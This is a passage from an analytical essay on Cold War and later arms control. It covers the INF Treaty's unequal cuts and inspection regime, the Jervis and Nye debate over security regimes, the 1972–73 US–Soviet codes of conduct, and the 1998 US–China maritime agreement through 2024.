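If each destroyed missile counts as one unit of gain for the other side, the Soviet gain was 846 and the American gain 1,846. Grieco's formula then gives Moscow a utility of 846 − 1,000k, where k is its sensitivity to the gap in gains, so it should have refused the treaty if k was above about 0.85. But this count is misleading, because the American missiles could strike the Soviet Union itself, while the Soviet ones mostly threatened America's allies. Removing a Pershing II was therefore worth more to Moscow than removing an SS-20 was to Washington.

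### Why Moscow accepted the larger cut

The American deployment mattered because it gave the United States missiles to trade. It had none in place in 1981 and hundreds by 1987. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the weapons they feared most.

But the deployment alone had not changed Soviet policy. The Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had hardened Moscow's position. Soviet terms softened only after Gorbachev came to power, more than a year after the first missiles arrived. The Pershings gave him a reason to bargain for their removal, but his predecessors had faced the same missiles and offered much less.

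Economic strain helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev meant to free the country from that burden. Economic strain explains less about the terms of the INF Treaty, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and destroying them was also expensive. The large savings would have to come from later agreements, as Gorbachev recognized. He wanted a treaty halving long-range forces before Reagan left office, and saw the INF Treaty as the way to get the Americans to move toward one.

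Soviet generals had their own reason to want nuclear missiles out of Europe. Warsaw Pact plans assumed that their armies would advance 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops crossing a nuclear battlefield could not cover even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had overseen the drafting of the 1986 abolition plan, which Savranskaya and Blanton think was meant partly to preserve the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Former president Nixon and Henry Kissinger attacked the INF Treaty for leaving that advantage in place. On this view, the Soviet Union accepted a relative loss in missiles because its conventional forces would then count for more.

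That may have made the treaty easier for the generals to accept, but it does not fit Gorbachev's own conduct. He was also offering to cut conventional forces, and in December 1988 he announced large cuts without waiting for an agreement.

Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile that the Americans called the SS-23, against the wishes of his generals. The Soviet side had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Shultz threatened to deploy similar American missiles unless the treaty covered the Oka, and Gorbachev agreed to include it. Akhromeyev normally attended talks on such subjects, but Gorbachev did not invite him until that part of the meeting was over. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May 1987 a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square, and Gorbachev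 used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The Soviet Union destroyed all 239 of its declared Okas.

Gorbachev's change of aims is the strongest of the three explanations. The Pershings and the Soviet economy made a deal attractive, but neither required him to give up a missile that he could have argued was outside the treaty.

### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

Under the Reykjavik formula, each side could have kept 100 warheads, which meant 33 three-warhead SS-20s for the Soviet Union and 100 single-warhead missiles for the United States. An inspector who saw an SS-20 on a road in Siberia could not have told from that alone whether it was one of the permitted 33. To prove a violation, the United States would have had to locate 33 others at the same time.

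Spotting a single missile is enough to prove a violation of a ban, whereas under a ceiling the two sides could still argue about whether that missile was one of the permitted ones. Suppose a government hides 20 banned missiles, and the other side has an independent 5 percent chance of spotting each one in a year. The probability of spotting at least one that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

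A ban also removes the activity that could hide a violation. The INF Treaty prohibited producing, flight-testing and possessing the missiles, and required both sides to give up the launchers and support equipment and close the missile bases. If the treaty had only limited the number of missiles, crews would have kept training and factories could have kept making replacements. A government that secretly kept missiles despite the ban could not openly test them or practise with them, and would gradually lose confidence that they worked.

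The advantage shrinks when a permitted weapon resembles a banned one. It also does not help much with undeclared missiles. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s missing from the Soviet declarations. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty. The United States complained of bad faith, and the new governments in Eastern Europe eventually got rid of the missiles.

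### How the inspections worked

Inspectors could check compliance with the treaty only if they knew what each side was supposed to have. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with maps and measurements, and updated them every six months.

In July and August 1988 teams of ten inspectors visited the declared sites to check the first lists. American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency. The teams recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items that the treaty covered. A special American team measured randomly chosen Soviet missiles, and later inspectors used the measurements to recognise each type.

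After these first visits, each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. The visiting team landed at an agreed airport and then named the site it wanted to inspect. Within an hour, the host had to stop all missiles and launchers covered by the treaty from leaving that site. It had nine hours to get the inspectors there, and they could normally stay for 24 hours.

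Inspectors also checked the type and number of missiles before they were destroyed, then watched crews burn the rocket motors or cut up the cruise missiles. Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union destroyed some SS-20s this way.

Verification was hardest at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Its missile plant had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and left the plant in similar containers and railway cars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. They could also X-ray missile containers and open eight of them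 a year.

The United States had no comparable plant, but the Soviet Union wanted equal treatment. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch a factory at Magna that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the factory each week.

The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute that Harahan describes. On 1 March 1990 a missile left the Votkinsk plant by rail, and the Americans asked to scan it. Soviet officials had not yet approved the machine, and worried about its safety and what would happen to the recorded images. The railway car waited in the American compound for nine days. The Soviets then took it away, along with two more missiles, without letting the Americans X-ray any of them. The Americans did measure the cars by hand and look inside the first missile's container. The United States protested, and both governments sent experts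 to Votkinsk. By the end of the month they had agreed on new procedures and the machine was running.

Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The American total was higher mainly because the Soviet Union had many more sites.

### What the inspectors could not see

For decades the United States had asked for on-site inspection and the Soviet Union had refused. In the spring of 1987 Soviet negotiators began offering inspections "anytime, anywhere", which was more than the American government would accept at its own facilities. That December, during talks on long-range weapons, the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied "We cannot agree to that" when Akhromeyev proposed letting inspectors count the bombs on each aircraft.

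The treaty gave inspectors access only to what they needed to check. They could not enter the Votkinsk or Magna factories. They had to keep their X-ray equipment outside the missile containers, and when they opened a container, the missile had to stay inside. At bases, they could look only into buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold something the treaty banned. If the host country had covered a large object for secrecy, it could show that the object was not a missile by lifting part of the cover, or by weighing or measuring the object.

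During visits to missile bases, the host's escorts also took any photographs the inspectors requested, and each side kept a copy. The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure, but only with permission. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove its nuclear warhead and guidance system. This protected their designs from the other side, but it also left the nuclear material available for other uses.

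General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, acknowledged in 1988 that inspectors could go only to specific sites. The United States had to rely on satellites and intelligence for the rest of the country. Lajoie still thought the visits gave it more confidence in Soviet compliance and a better understanding of Soviet forces.

### The 9M729 dispute and the end of the treaty

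The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. By then 12 successor states of the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, but no other country with intermediate-range missiles had joined. In February 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that several of Russia's neighbours were developing missiles that Russia could not have. That October, Moscow and Washington invited other governments to join the ban, without success.

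In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The accusation concerned Russia's use of a treaty exception that allowed a side to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a shorter distance. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

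Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's container and launcher. This did not settle the dispute, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which visitors could not judge from a container. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Baker counts the INF inspection system among those with no known major failures, and American intelligence eventually detected the 9M729. But by then neither side had a right to inspect, and detecting the missile did not make Russia give it up.

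China gave Washington another reason to leave. It had never been a party to the treaty, and in 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China joined. China refused to join because it would have had to destroy most of its missiles. Two rivals that gave up a weapon fell behind a third country that kept it, which is the reverse of Snidal's point about outsiders.

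President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. His administration gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, using the type of launcher that Russia had complained about.

Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did, although NATO said the 9M729 was already in service. In April 2024 the US Army took its new Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise, citing American deployments. It stationed the Oreshnik in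 Belarus that December and fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026.

### Had the rivalry already faded?

The unequal cuts are weaker evidence than they seem that rivals can overcome a concern for relative gains. By early 1987 Gorbachev had become less afraid of the United States, and on Powell's theory a state should care less about gaps in gains when it is less afraid of attack. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that his fear of SDI had faded, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work, and that two summits had made him more willing to trust Reagan. Chernyaev's diary suggests that Gorbachev had already concluded in 1986 that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed.

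The change was much smaller elsewhere. Soviet officers protested about the Oka until a week before the signing, and party officials threatened some of them with disciplinary action. In November 1987 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that the reforms would give the Soviet Union a breathing space before a further build-up, and that Gorbachev would accept only cuts that preserved Soviet advantages. Reagan instructed his officials that the summit must not interfere with a strong defence budget or SDI.

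The INF Treaty passed when only one of the two leaders, Gorbachev, had largely stopped comparing the two sides' missile numbers. The Soviet Union had to give up more missiles, and Gorbachev could overrule his generals. Suspicion remained strong in Washington, but Reagan could show the Senate terms that favoured the United States. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that two equally suspicious governments could agree on unequal cuts.

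The inspections are better evidence of what suspicious governments can do. Colonel George Connell, one of the American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", and the system let him act on that scepticism without entering the factory. The inspections also gave both governments some practice before they risked more. As Baker points out, they inspected intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range ones under the START treaty of 1991.

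## Jervis's security regimes and the codes of conduct of 1972–73

The superpowers mostly kept their agreements when each could watch the other and retaliate. In 1982, before the INF Treaty, Robert Jervis concluded that they had not gone further and formed a security regime, his term for shared principles, rules and norms that lead states to restrain themselves on security matters because they expect others to do the same.

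The two governments had twice promised in writing to behave much as a security regime requires. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972 and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. These general codes of conduct are a good test of Jervis's verdict because they depended almost entirely on each side's willingness to restrain itself.

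### More than short-run self-interest

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, quotes Jervis's requirement that cooperation in a regime be "more than the following of short-run self-interest". Both sides in the Korean War observed limits, such as not attacking some of the enemy's bases outside Korea, but Jervis did not count these limits as a regime. Each side was weighing the harm it expected to suffer if it attacked at the time, and would behave differently once that expectation changed.

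The same test separates two theories of the balance of power, in which states prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. Kenneth Waltz thought that states block each other's ambitions, so none has to hold back voluntarily. Morton Kaplan thought that the system also needs rules, such as a rule against destroying another major power even when a state could. Only Kaplan's version is a regime, because in it states restrain themselves.

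A government in a regime therefore gives something up without getting anything specific in return. It expects others to do the same for it later, although no one has promised to.

Jervis thought regimes were harder to form in security than in economics. Security is often competitive, and mistakes can be fatal. Governments also find it hard to tell how much security they have or need, whereas they can count exports. But he added that the degree of conflict matters more than the subject, so some security problems may be easier to solve than some economic ones.

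He set four conditions for a security regime:

- The great powers must want one, which means preferring a regulated world to one in which each state looks after itself.
- Each must believe that the others share this aim.
- None of them may believe that expansion is the best way to be safe.
- All of them must regard war, and the pursuit of security on their own, as costly.

A government can want a security regime and still refuse to join one because it misjudges its rival. A regime may also fail to form even when every government wants only to be safe. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) quotes a minister of Catherine the Great as saying, "that which stops growing begins to rot". A state that believes this will keep expanding to stay safe, even if it has no other reason to want its neighbours' land.

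### The Concert of Europe

Jervis's one clear example was the Concert of Europe. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia consulted each other on Europe's main disputes, and France soon joined them. In *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis (1985) dates the system from 1815 to 1854 but considers it strong only until 1822. The powers did not press every advantage or exploit each other's temporary weaknesses. Jervis found only two other candidates, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, and doubted whether either had really formed.

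All three followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the others. Such a war creates ties among the winners and makes them see the loser as unusually dangerous. The winners then find it harder to change partners freely, as a balance of power requires, and become reluctant to use war as an ordinary tool of policy.

In Jervis's account, this changes the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that exploiting a partner is worth 10 to a state, mutual cooperation 6 and mutual competition 2. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, a state that exploits its partner gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. After a ruinous war, mutual competition might be worth 0 and cooperation 9. Exploitation would then gain the state only 1 and lose it 9 in every later round,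 so a 10 percent chance of another round is enough. Cooperation is also easier if a betrayed state ends up only slightly worse off than under open competition.

These conditions fade as memories of the war weaken, the defeated state comes to look normal, and each ally remembers its own sacrifices better than the others'. By 1972 the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was long over. Nuclear weapons made war look at least as destructive as it had in 1815, but they did not create a bond like that of wartime allies.

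Humphreys points out in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* that if concerts form only after a great war, as Jervis argues, governments cannot set one up to prevent such a war.

Other scholars doubt that the Concert was a regime at all. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, quotes Korina Kagan, who studied the Concert's handling of the Greek revolt of the 1820s and concluded that believers in institutions had lost their strongest security case. Lindley compares the Concert's first five crises with the partition of Poland in 1772, when the powers had no common forum, and takes a middle position. With five states, a single round of two-way talks takes ten separate meetings. Meeting together let the powers learn what each wanted, and make threats, more quickly. During the dispute over Poland and Saxony in 1814–15, three powers made a secret alliance and revealed it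 the next day, and the other two backed down.

Lindley finds that the powers often used coercion and shared only one real norm, which was to meet in a crisis. If this is right, Jervis's standard is so strict that even his best example may not meet it.

### A shared fear that each side could exploit

Jervis judged that US–Soviet relations in 1982 were not a security regime. The two sides did have rules, but the rules directly reflected each side's power and interests and had little force of their own.

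Jervis argued that both governments' strong wish to avoid nuclear war was not enough for a security regime, because either side could prevent war alone by giving way. Each could therefore press its demands and leave the other to concede, as in a game of chicken.

Suppose that a government values winning a dispute at 10, giving way at 0 and a nuclear war at −1,000. Standing firm is then better than giving way if the chance that the other side also stands firm, which would cause a war, is below about 1 percent. If war were ten times worse, that threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent, but the other side would also have more reason to yield. So a greater fear of war does not necessarily make a government more restrained.

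The danger of nuclear war can also make smaller conflicts look safer. If each side is confident that the other will not escalate, it may feel freer to arm a client or support a coup. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox.

The superpowers did not always behave so ruthlessly. Jervis thinks that in the Cuban missile crisis Khrushchev could probably have obtained more for his concessions, such as a public American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy probably didn't need to make that promise even in secret. Both held back because failure would have been too dangerous. But they did so when war was already close, and a regime should start working much earlier.

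### The two codes of conduct

In the twelve-point Basic Principles, the two governments promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, to exercise restraint and to settle differences peacefully. They also agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with these aims. This comes close to renouncing relative gains, but the document did not define an unfair advantage. It had no procedure for complaints or means of verification.

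The two sides also understood its main terms differently. The first principle committed them to "peaceful coexistence", which an American reader might take to suggest an end to the contest. But Jervis notes that even in the late Brezhnev years, Soviet leaders thought it their responsibility to support "progressive" movements in the Third World. They also valued the document's reference to equality, which they took as American recognition that the Soviet Union was now a power of the same rank.

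The agreement of June 1973 began as a Soviet proposal that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Washington objected because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack with conventional forces. The final text made renouncing the use of nuclear weapons an objective instead of an obligation. Each side agreed to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, its allies or third countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". If a risk of nuclear conflict appeared, they would begin urgent consultations.

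A further article preserved the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies. Most of the likely confrontations involved an ally or a client, so either government could usually find an exception that covered what it wanted to do. Neither code specified which superpower should give way in a crisis, whereas the naval agreement had set out which manoeuvres captains should avoid, and so who should turn away.

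### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, less than four months after the second signing, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days earlier and had begun flying their advisers' families out of both countries, but they did not warn Washington. Whether their silence broke the Basic Principles is debatable. A warning might have helped prevent a dangerous confrontation, but it would have betrayed two Soviet partners. Brezhnev could point out that he had told Nixon in June that war was likely unless the two of them arranged a settlement.

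Each superpower then flew weapons to its own side. The two governments also drafted a ceasefire resolution together when Kissinger went to Moscow on 20 October, and the Security Council adopted it on 22 October. But the fighting continued, and Israeli forces cut off an Egyptian army east of the Suez Canal. Egypt asked both superpowers to send troops, which prompted Brezhnev to warn on 24 October that he might act alone.

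The American alert that night covered forces around the world, including nuclear forces, and began before Nixon's reply went out. American officials intended Soviet intelligence to notice it. The June agreement had called for consultations when nuclear conflict threatened. The two governments did exchange messages, but the consultations consisted of a Soviet threat to intervene and an American nuclear alert. Egypt withdrew its request, and the Security Council set up a peacekeeping force without superpower troops.

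Both governments pursued the kind of advantage they had renounced in the codes, and neither had expected the codes to override its aims in the Middle East. Jervis quotes Kissinger as saying that a principal purpose of American policy there was "to reduce the role and influence of the Soviet Union", just as Moscow sought to reduce American influence. Snyder (1988) describes a Soviet strategy of combining détente with support for "progressive forces" in the Third World, which Brezhnev hoped would shift the worldwide balance of power in his favour.

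Governments also faced little retaliation for breaking the codes. An American captain who ignored the naval rules could expect Soviet crews to harass his own ship, but a government that sought too much influence in Cairo faced no similar response. The war might still have been worse without the contacts that détente had encouraged. The resolution drafted in Moscow shows that those contacts were useful, but the leaders could have had them without promising to forgo advantages.

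The codes may even have done harm by raising expectations. Jervis describes an argument that Nixon and Kissinger could win American support for détente only by exaggerating its benefits, which made Americans likely to reject the policy when those benefits did not appear. With expectations raised, critics could easily cite a vague promise to allege bad faith, and diplomats had no way to settle the charge.

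### Nye's partial regimes

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, accepted in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relationship. But he thought Jervis had looked at too large a unit, because rules could constrain the two governments on one subject while they competed freely on others. Nye identified five such areas, in which the two sides had learned to different degrees: destructive power, control problems, proliferation, arms race stability and deterrent force structure.

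The lesson about destructive power was that nuclear war could serve no sensible political purpose. Not all Soviet officers accepted this at once. According to Nye's notes, General Talenskii wrote in 1965 that thermonuclear war as an instrument of politics was a dangerous illusion. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin replied that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance would lead to fatalism. The restraint that existed remained mostly unwritten. Neither side used its nuclear weapons or openly went to war with the other.

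Both governments also learned that they could lose control of their own forces through an accident, a false alarm or an unauthorised order. This led to the hotline, the naval rules and permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. The superpowers' interests were closest on this problem, because neither had reason to want the other's weapons to go off by mistake.

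Both superpowers learned about proliferation from helping other countries. The Soviet Union assisted the Chinese nuclear programme in the 1950s and soon had a hostile nuclear power on its border. The United States exported civilian technology under the Atoms for Peace programme. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye explains that Washington hoped its exports would persuade countries to use the technology only for peaceful purposes and would give the United States some leverage over them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. By then both superpowers supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which asked most other countries to give up weapons that the superpowers would keep. The treaty gave them a common advantage over third countries,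 which helps to explain why rivals could agree on it.

On arms race stability, the two countries learned that a build-up by one would provoke the other, and that predictable limits could save both money. Nye cites Condoleezza Rice's 1986 paper "SALT as a Limited Security Regime". The lesson was incomplete, since both countries kept adding warheads to their permitted launchers.

The two sides had more trouble making rules from what they learned about the structure of their deterrent forces. Both wanted missiles that could survive an attack, but both also built land-based MIRVs that threatened the other's silos. Some of the learning was imitation. After seeing the Soviet Union keep its rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that doing the same might be safe enough. This informed American planning but restrained neither country.

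Nye's argument has a weak point here. A government can learn a better way to pursue an old goal, or it can change the goal. Finding a safer base for a missile is the first kind of learning and requires no trust in the rival. Jervis could say the same of the locks on warheads, which each country would want whatever the other did. In his notes, Nye also cites writers who doubted that Soviet leaders had learned as much as American optimists believed.

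But Jervis's contrast between regimes and self-interest is less sharp than it seems. He described the statesmen of the Concert as following a broader, longer-run self-interest than usual, which they had learned from two decades of war. If that counted as a regime in 1815, states that learned to take a longer view of their interests in the nuclear age could also form one, at least on a single subject.

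### Rivals with incompatible aims

In his 2001 essay, written after some Soviet records had been opened, Jervis asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma. If it had been, both sides would have preferred the existing order to the risks of expansion, and fear of exploitation would have been the main obstacle between them. He concluded that the Cold War contained elements of a security dilemma but was fundamentally a clash of social systems.

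American leaders would gladly have kept the existing order, which favoured them. Soviet leaders believed history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. When Kennedy complained at Vienna in 1961 that Moscow was trying to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States, Khrushchev replied that communism's victory was a matter of scientific analysis. The United States also often took the offensive, because it feared that one loss would lead to others. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which a state may want only safety but cannot feel safe while its rival prospers.

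Neither side therefore met his third condition for a regime, even though American motives were mainly defensive. The second condition was not met either, because neither government believed that the other would accept the status quo. Better wording in the Basic Principles would not have solved either problem.

A code between the superpowers also rested on the assumption that they could control events. Jervis notes that local actors started most of the Third World conflicts that damaged relations, and that Moscow usually took advantage of opportunities instead of creating them. Egypt and Syria, which had not signed either code, started the October 1973 war.

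Jervis found more of a true security dilemma in the arms competition once the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate, from the mid-1960s. After that, most leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to use superiority for political gain. Mutual security became possible only when each side was willing to give up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that denied it to the other. The record of the agreements fits this account well. Limits on weapons and rules for ships dealt with dangers that both sides wanted to reduce, while the codes tried to restrain a contest for influence that both still hoped to win.

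The evidence is inconclusive. Soviet documents often describe the Western threat vaguely, and Jervis warns that even complete records might not show how Moscow would have responded to a more conciliatory United States. MIRVs are also a difficult case for his argument, because Nixon wanted a lead partly to use it in future confrontations.

### Which agreements were regimes?

Judged by their record, the agreements qualify as follows under the two definitions:

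| Agreement | Jervis: mutual restraint beyond short-run interest | Nye: rules that constrain both sides on one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | No | Yes, together with the later duties to give notice |
| Incidents at Sea | Probably, on a small scale | Yes |
| ABM Treaty and SALT | Partly | Yes, while the limits lasted |
| Basic Principles and Prevention of Nuclear War | No | No |
| INF Treaty | Doubtful | Yes, until the dispute over the 9M729 |

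The naval agreement best fits Jervis's definition of a security regime. In 1983 the Soviet Navy had an immediate reason to keep obstructing the search for the Korean airliner, but it apparently stopped in order to preserve an arrangement it expected to need later. A sceptic could call this ordinary self-interest, since American ships could soon have retaliated, but the same objection applies to the Concert of Europe.

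Under SALT, both countries kept to limits that had expired or had never come into force. Narrow self-interest would not predict that much restraint, although the limits were fairly easy to live with. Gorbachev also went beyond short-run interest when he gave up the Oka missile, but the United States made no similar sacrifice, and a security regime requires restraint from more than one side.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* says that 25 years of arms control produced a detailed web of constraints on the superpowers' nuclear behaviour, which supports Nye's case that rules existed and mattered. But the way the limits ended supports Jervis. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 when it wanted defences that the treaty forbade, and Russia tested a banned missile when it wanted one. The rules could shape how each government pursued its interests,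 but they seldom held once a government decided that its interests had changed.

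## The US–China military maritime agreement, 1998 to 2026

The United States tried the naval model again with China. *US Return to Asia* (2012), a commentary on the translation site Watching America, dates constant friction between the two navies from the mid-1990s. On 19 January 1998, the American secretary of defense, William Cohen, and the Chinese defence minister, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing. It adopted the yearly meetings of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement but none of its rules for captains and pilots. The two militaries added such rules only in 2014 and 2015. Dangerous encounters continued even then, and China repeatedly broke off contact. The model has worked much less well with China than it did with the Soviet Union, partly because the 1998 agreement was weaker and partly because China had less to gain.

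### What the 1998 agreement kept

The American delegation avoided the words "incidents at sea". David Winkler, who advised it, explains in his article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the phrase recalled the Cold War and that Washington did not want that kind of relationship with China.

The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), in "The World and Japan" Database, provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, led by an admiral or general from each side, with working groups of specialists. The details of the talks stay private, as they did between the Americans and the Soviets. The agreement lists avoiding accidents, interpreting the Rules of the Road and communicating when ships meet only as suggested topics for the meetings, and it does not require captains to stay clear of other ships.

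The two sides also have to agree on every agenda item, so either can keep out an awkward subject. They can hold a special meeting after an accident only if both want one. The 1998 text lacks the 1972 agreement's requirement that the navies exchange information about collisions.

| | 1972 agreement | 1998 agreement | Added in 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed for | The two governments | The two defence ministries | The two defence ministries |
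| Rules for ships | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rules for aircraft | Yes | No | Yes, for aircraft that meet in the air |
| Special signals | Yes, from the first year | No | Yes, from a multilateral code |
| Yearly meeting | Yes | Yes | Uses the 1998 meetings |

### The EP-3 and the *Impeccable*

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, the American ambassador had trouble getting Chinese officials to take his calls.

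Griffiths (2010) concludes in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, a study for the US Naval War College, that the agreement appears to have helped neither to prevent the collision nor to resolve the dispute. The two militaries kept meeting, but their session a year after the collision was only the third annual meeting in more than four years. The Office of International Information Programs (2002), part of the State Department, called that session professional and cooperative, and the Americans toured a Chinese naval ship.

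In March 2009 several Chinese vessels confronted the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed ocean surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. A military aircraft flew low over the ship, its bridge was lit up at night, and trawlers manoeuvred close to it. The confrontation involved searchlights, fire hoses and grappling hooks. The 1972 US–Soviet rules forbade lighting up a ship's bridge, but China had never accepted them. The trawlers also had civilian crews, although they seemed to be acting under official direction.

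Griffiths contrasts this with the Black Sea bumping of 1988, when the captains could speak to each other on the spot and their admirals later helped the two governments settle the dispute. He calls the experience with the *Impeccable* futile by comparison. This is a little unfair to the 1998 agreement, since a navy can't easily agree on signals with fishermen who conceal that they work for the state.

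### Rules at last, in 2014

The ship-to-ship signals missing from the US–China agreement came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of the region's navies held every two years. In 1994 the symposium considered a multilateral incidents-at-sea agreement and found too many drawbacks. It kept the idea of signals, and a working group produced a code in 2000. When the Chinese navy hosted the symposium at Qingdao in April 2014, 21 navies reconfirmed that they would use the code.

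That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters. One annex defined its terms. Another set rules for ships and borrowed from the 1972 agreement, including language against simulating attacks by aiming guns, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars (which direct a ship's weapons). A third annex, on encounters between aircraft, followed ten months later. The two sides now had rules to review at their meetings under the 1998 agreement. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) describes the meetings' purpose as avoiding unsafe incidents through open communication about each side's concerns.

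By then, China and the United States had, on paper, most of the measures that had worked between the Americans and the Soviets. Yet Winkler found at the end of 2023 that confrontations were still occurring in bursts, so a lack of rules cannot have been the whole problem.

### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

The United States and China had also copied the US–Soviet hotline, agreeing on a line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated President Joe Biden's Asia policy, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used such a line, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

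In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. China responded by cancelling several military exchanges, including the maritime safety meetings. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The United States said the balloon was for spying, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart soon after the balloon was shot down. The Chinese defence ministry refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

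In 2023 the situation was less dangerous than when Johnson sent his message about the *Liberty* in 1967, but Austin had a comparable message and nobody to give it to. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to decide what to say, as Soviet diplomats had waited for the Politburo in 1967. That cannot explain the refusal to talk in 2023, when the ministry gave its reason and Beijing was refusing in order to show displeasure.

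The maritime talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, about 28 months after the last session, which the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad dates to December 2021. The longest delay that Winkler records in the American–Soviet reviews was six months. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had promised Biden in November 2023 to reopen the military channels. According to VOV World, Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation, called the talks his command's primary means of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military. He added that American forces would keep operating wherever international law allowed, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

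High-level contact was still fragile. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). But the maritime officers met again the following April. Their meetings were less prestigious than the ministers', which may have made them less tempting to cancel.

### Why China had less to gain

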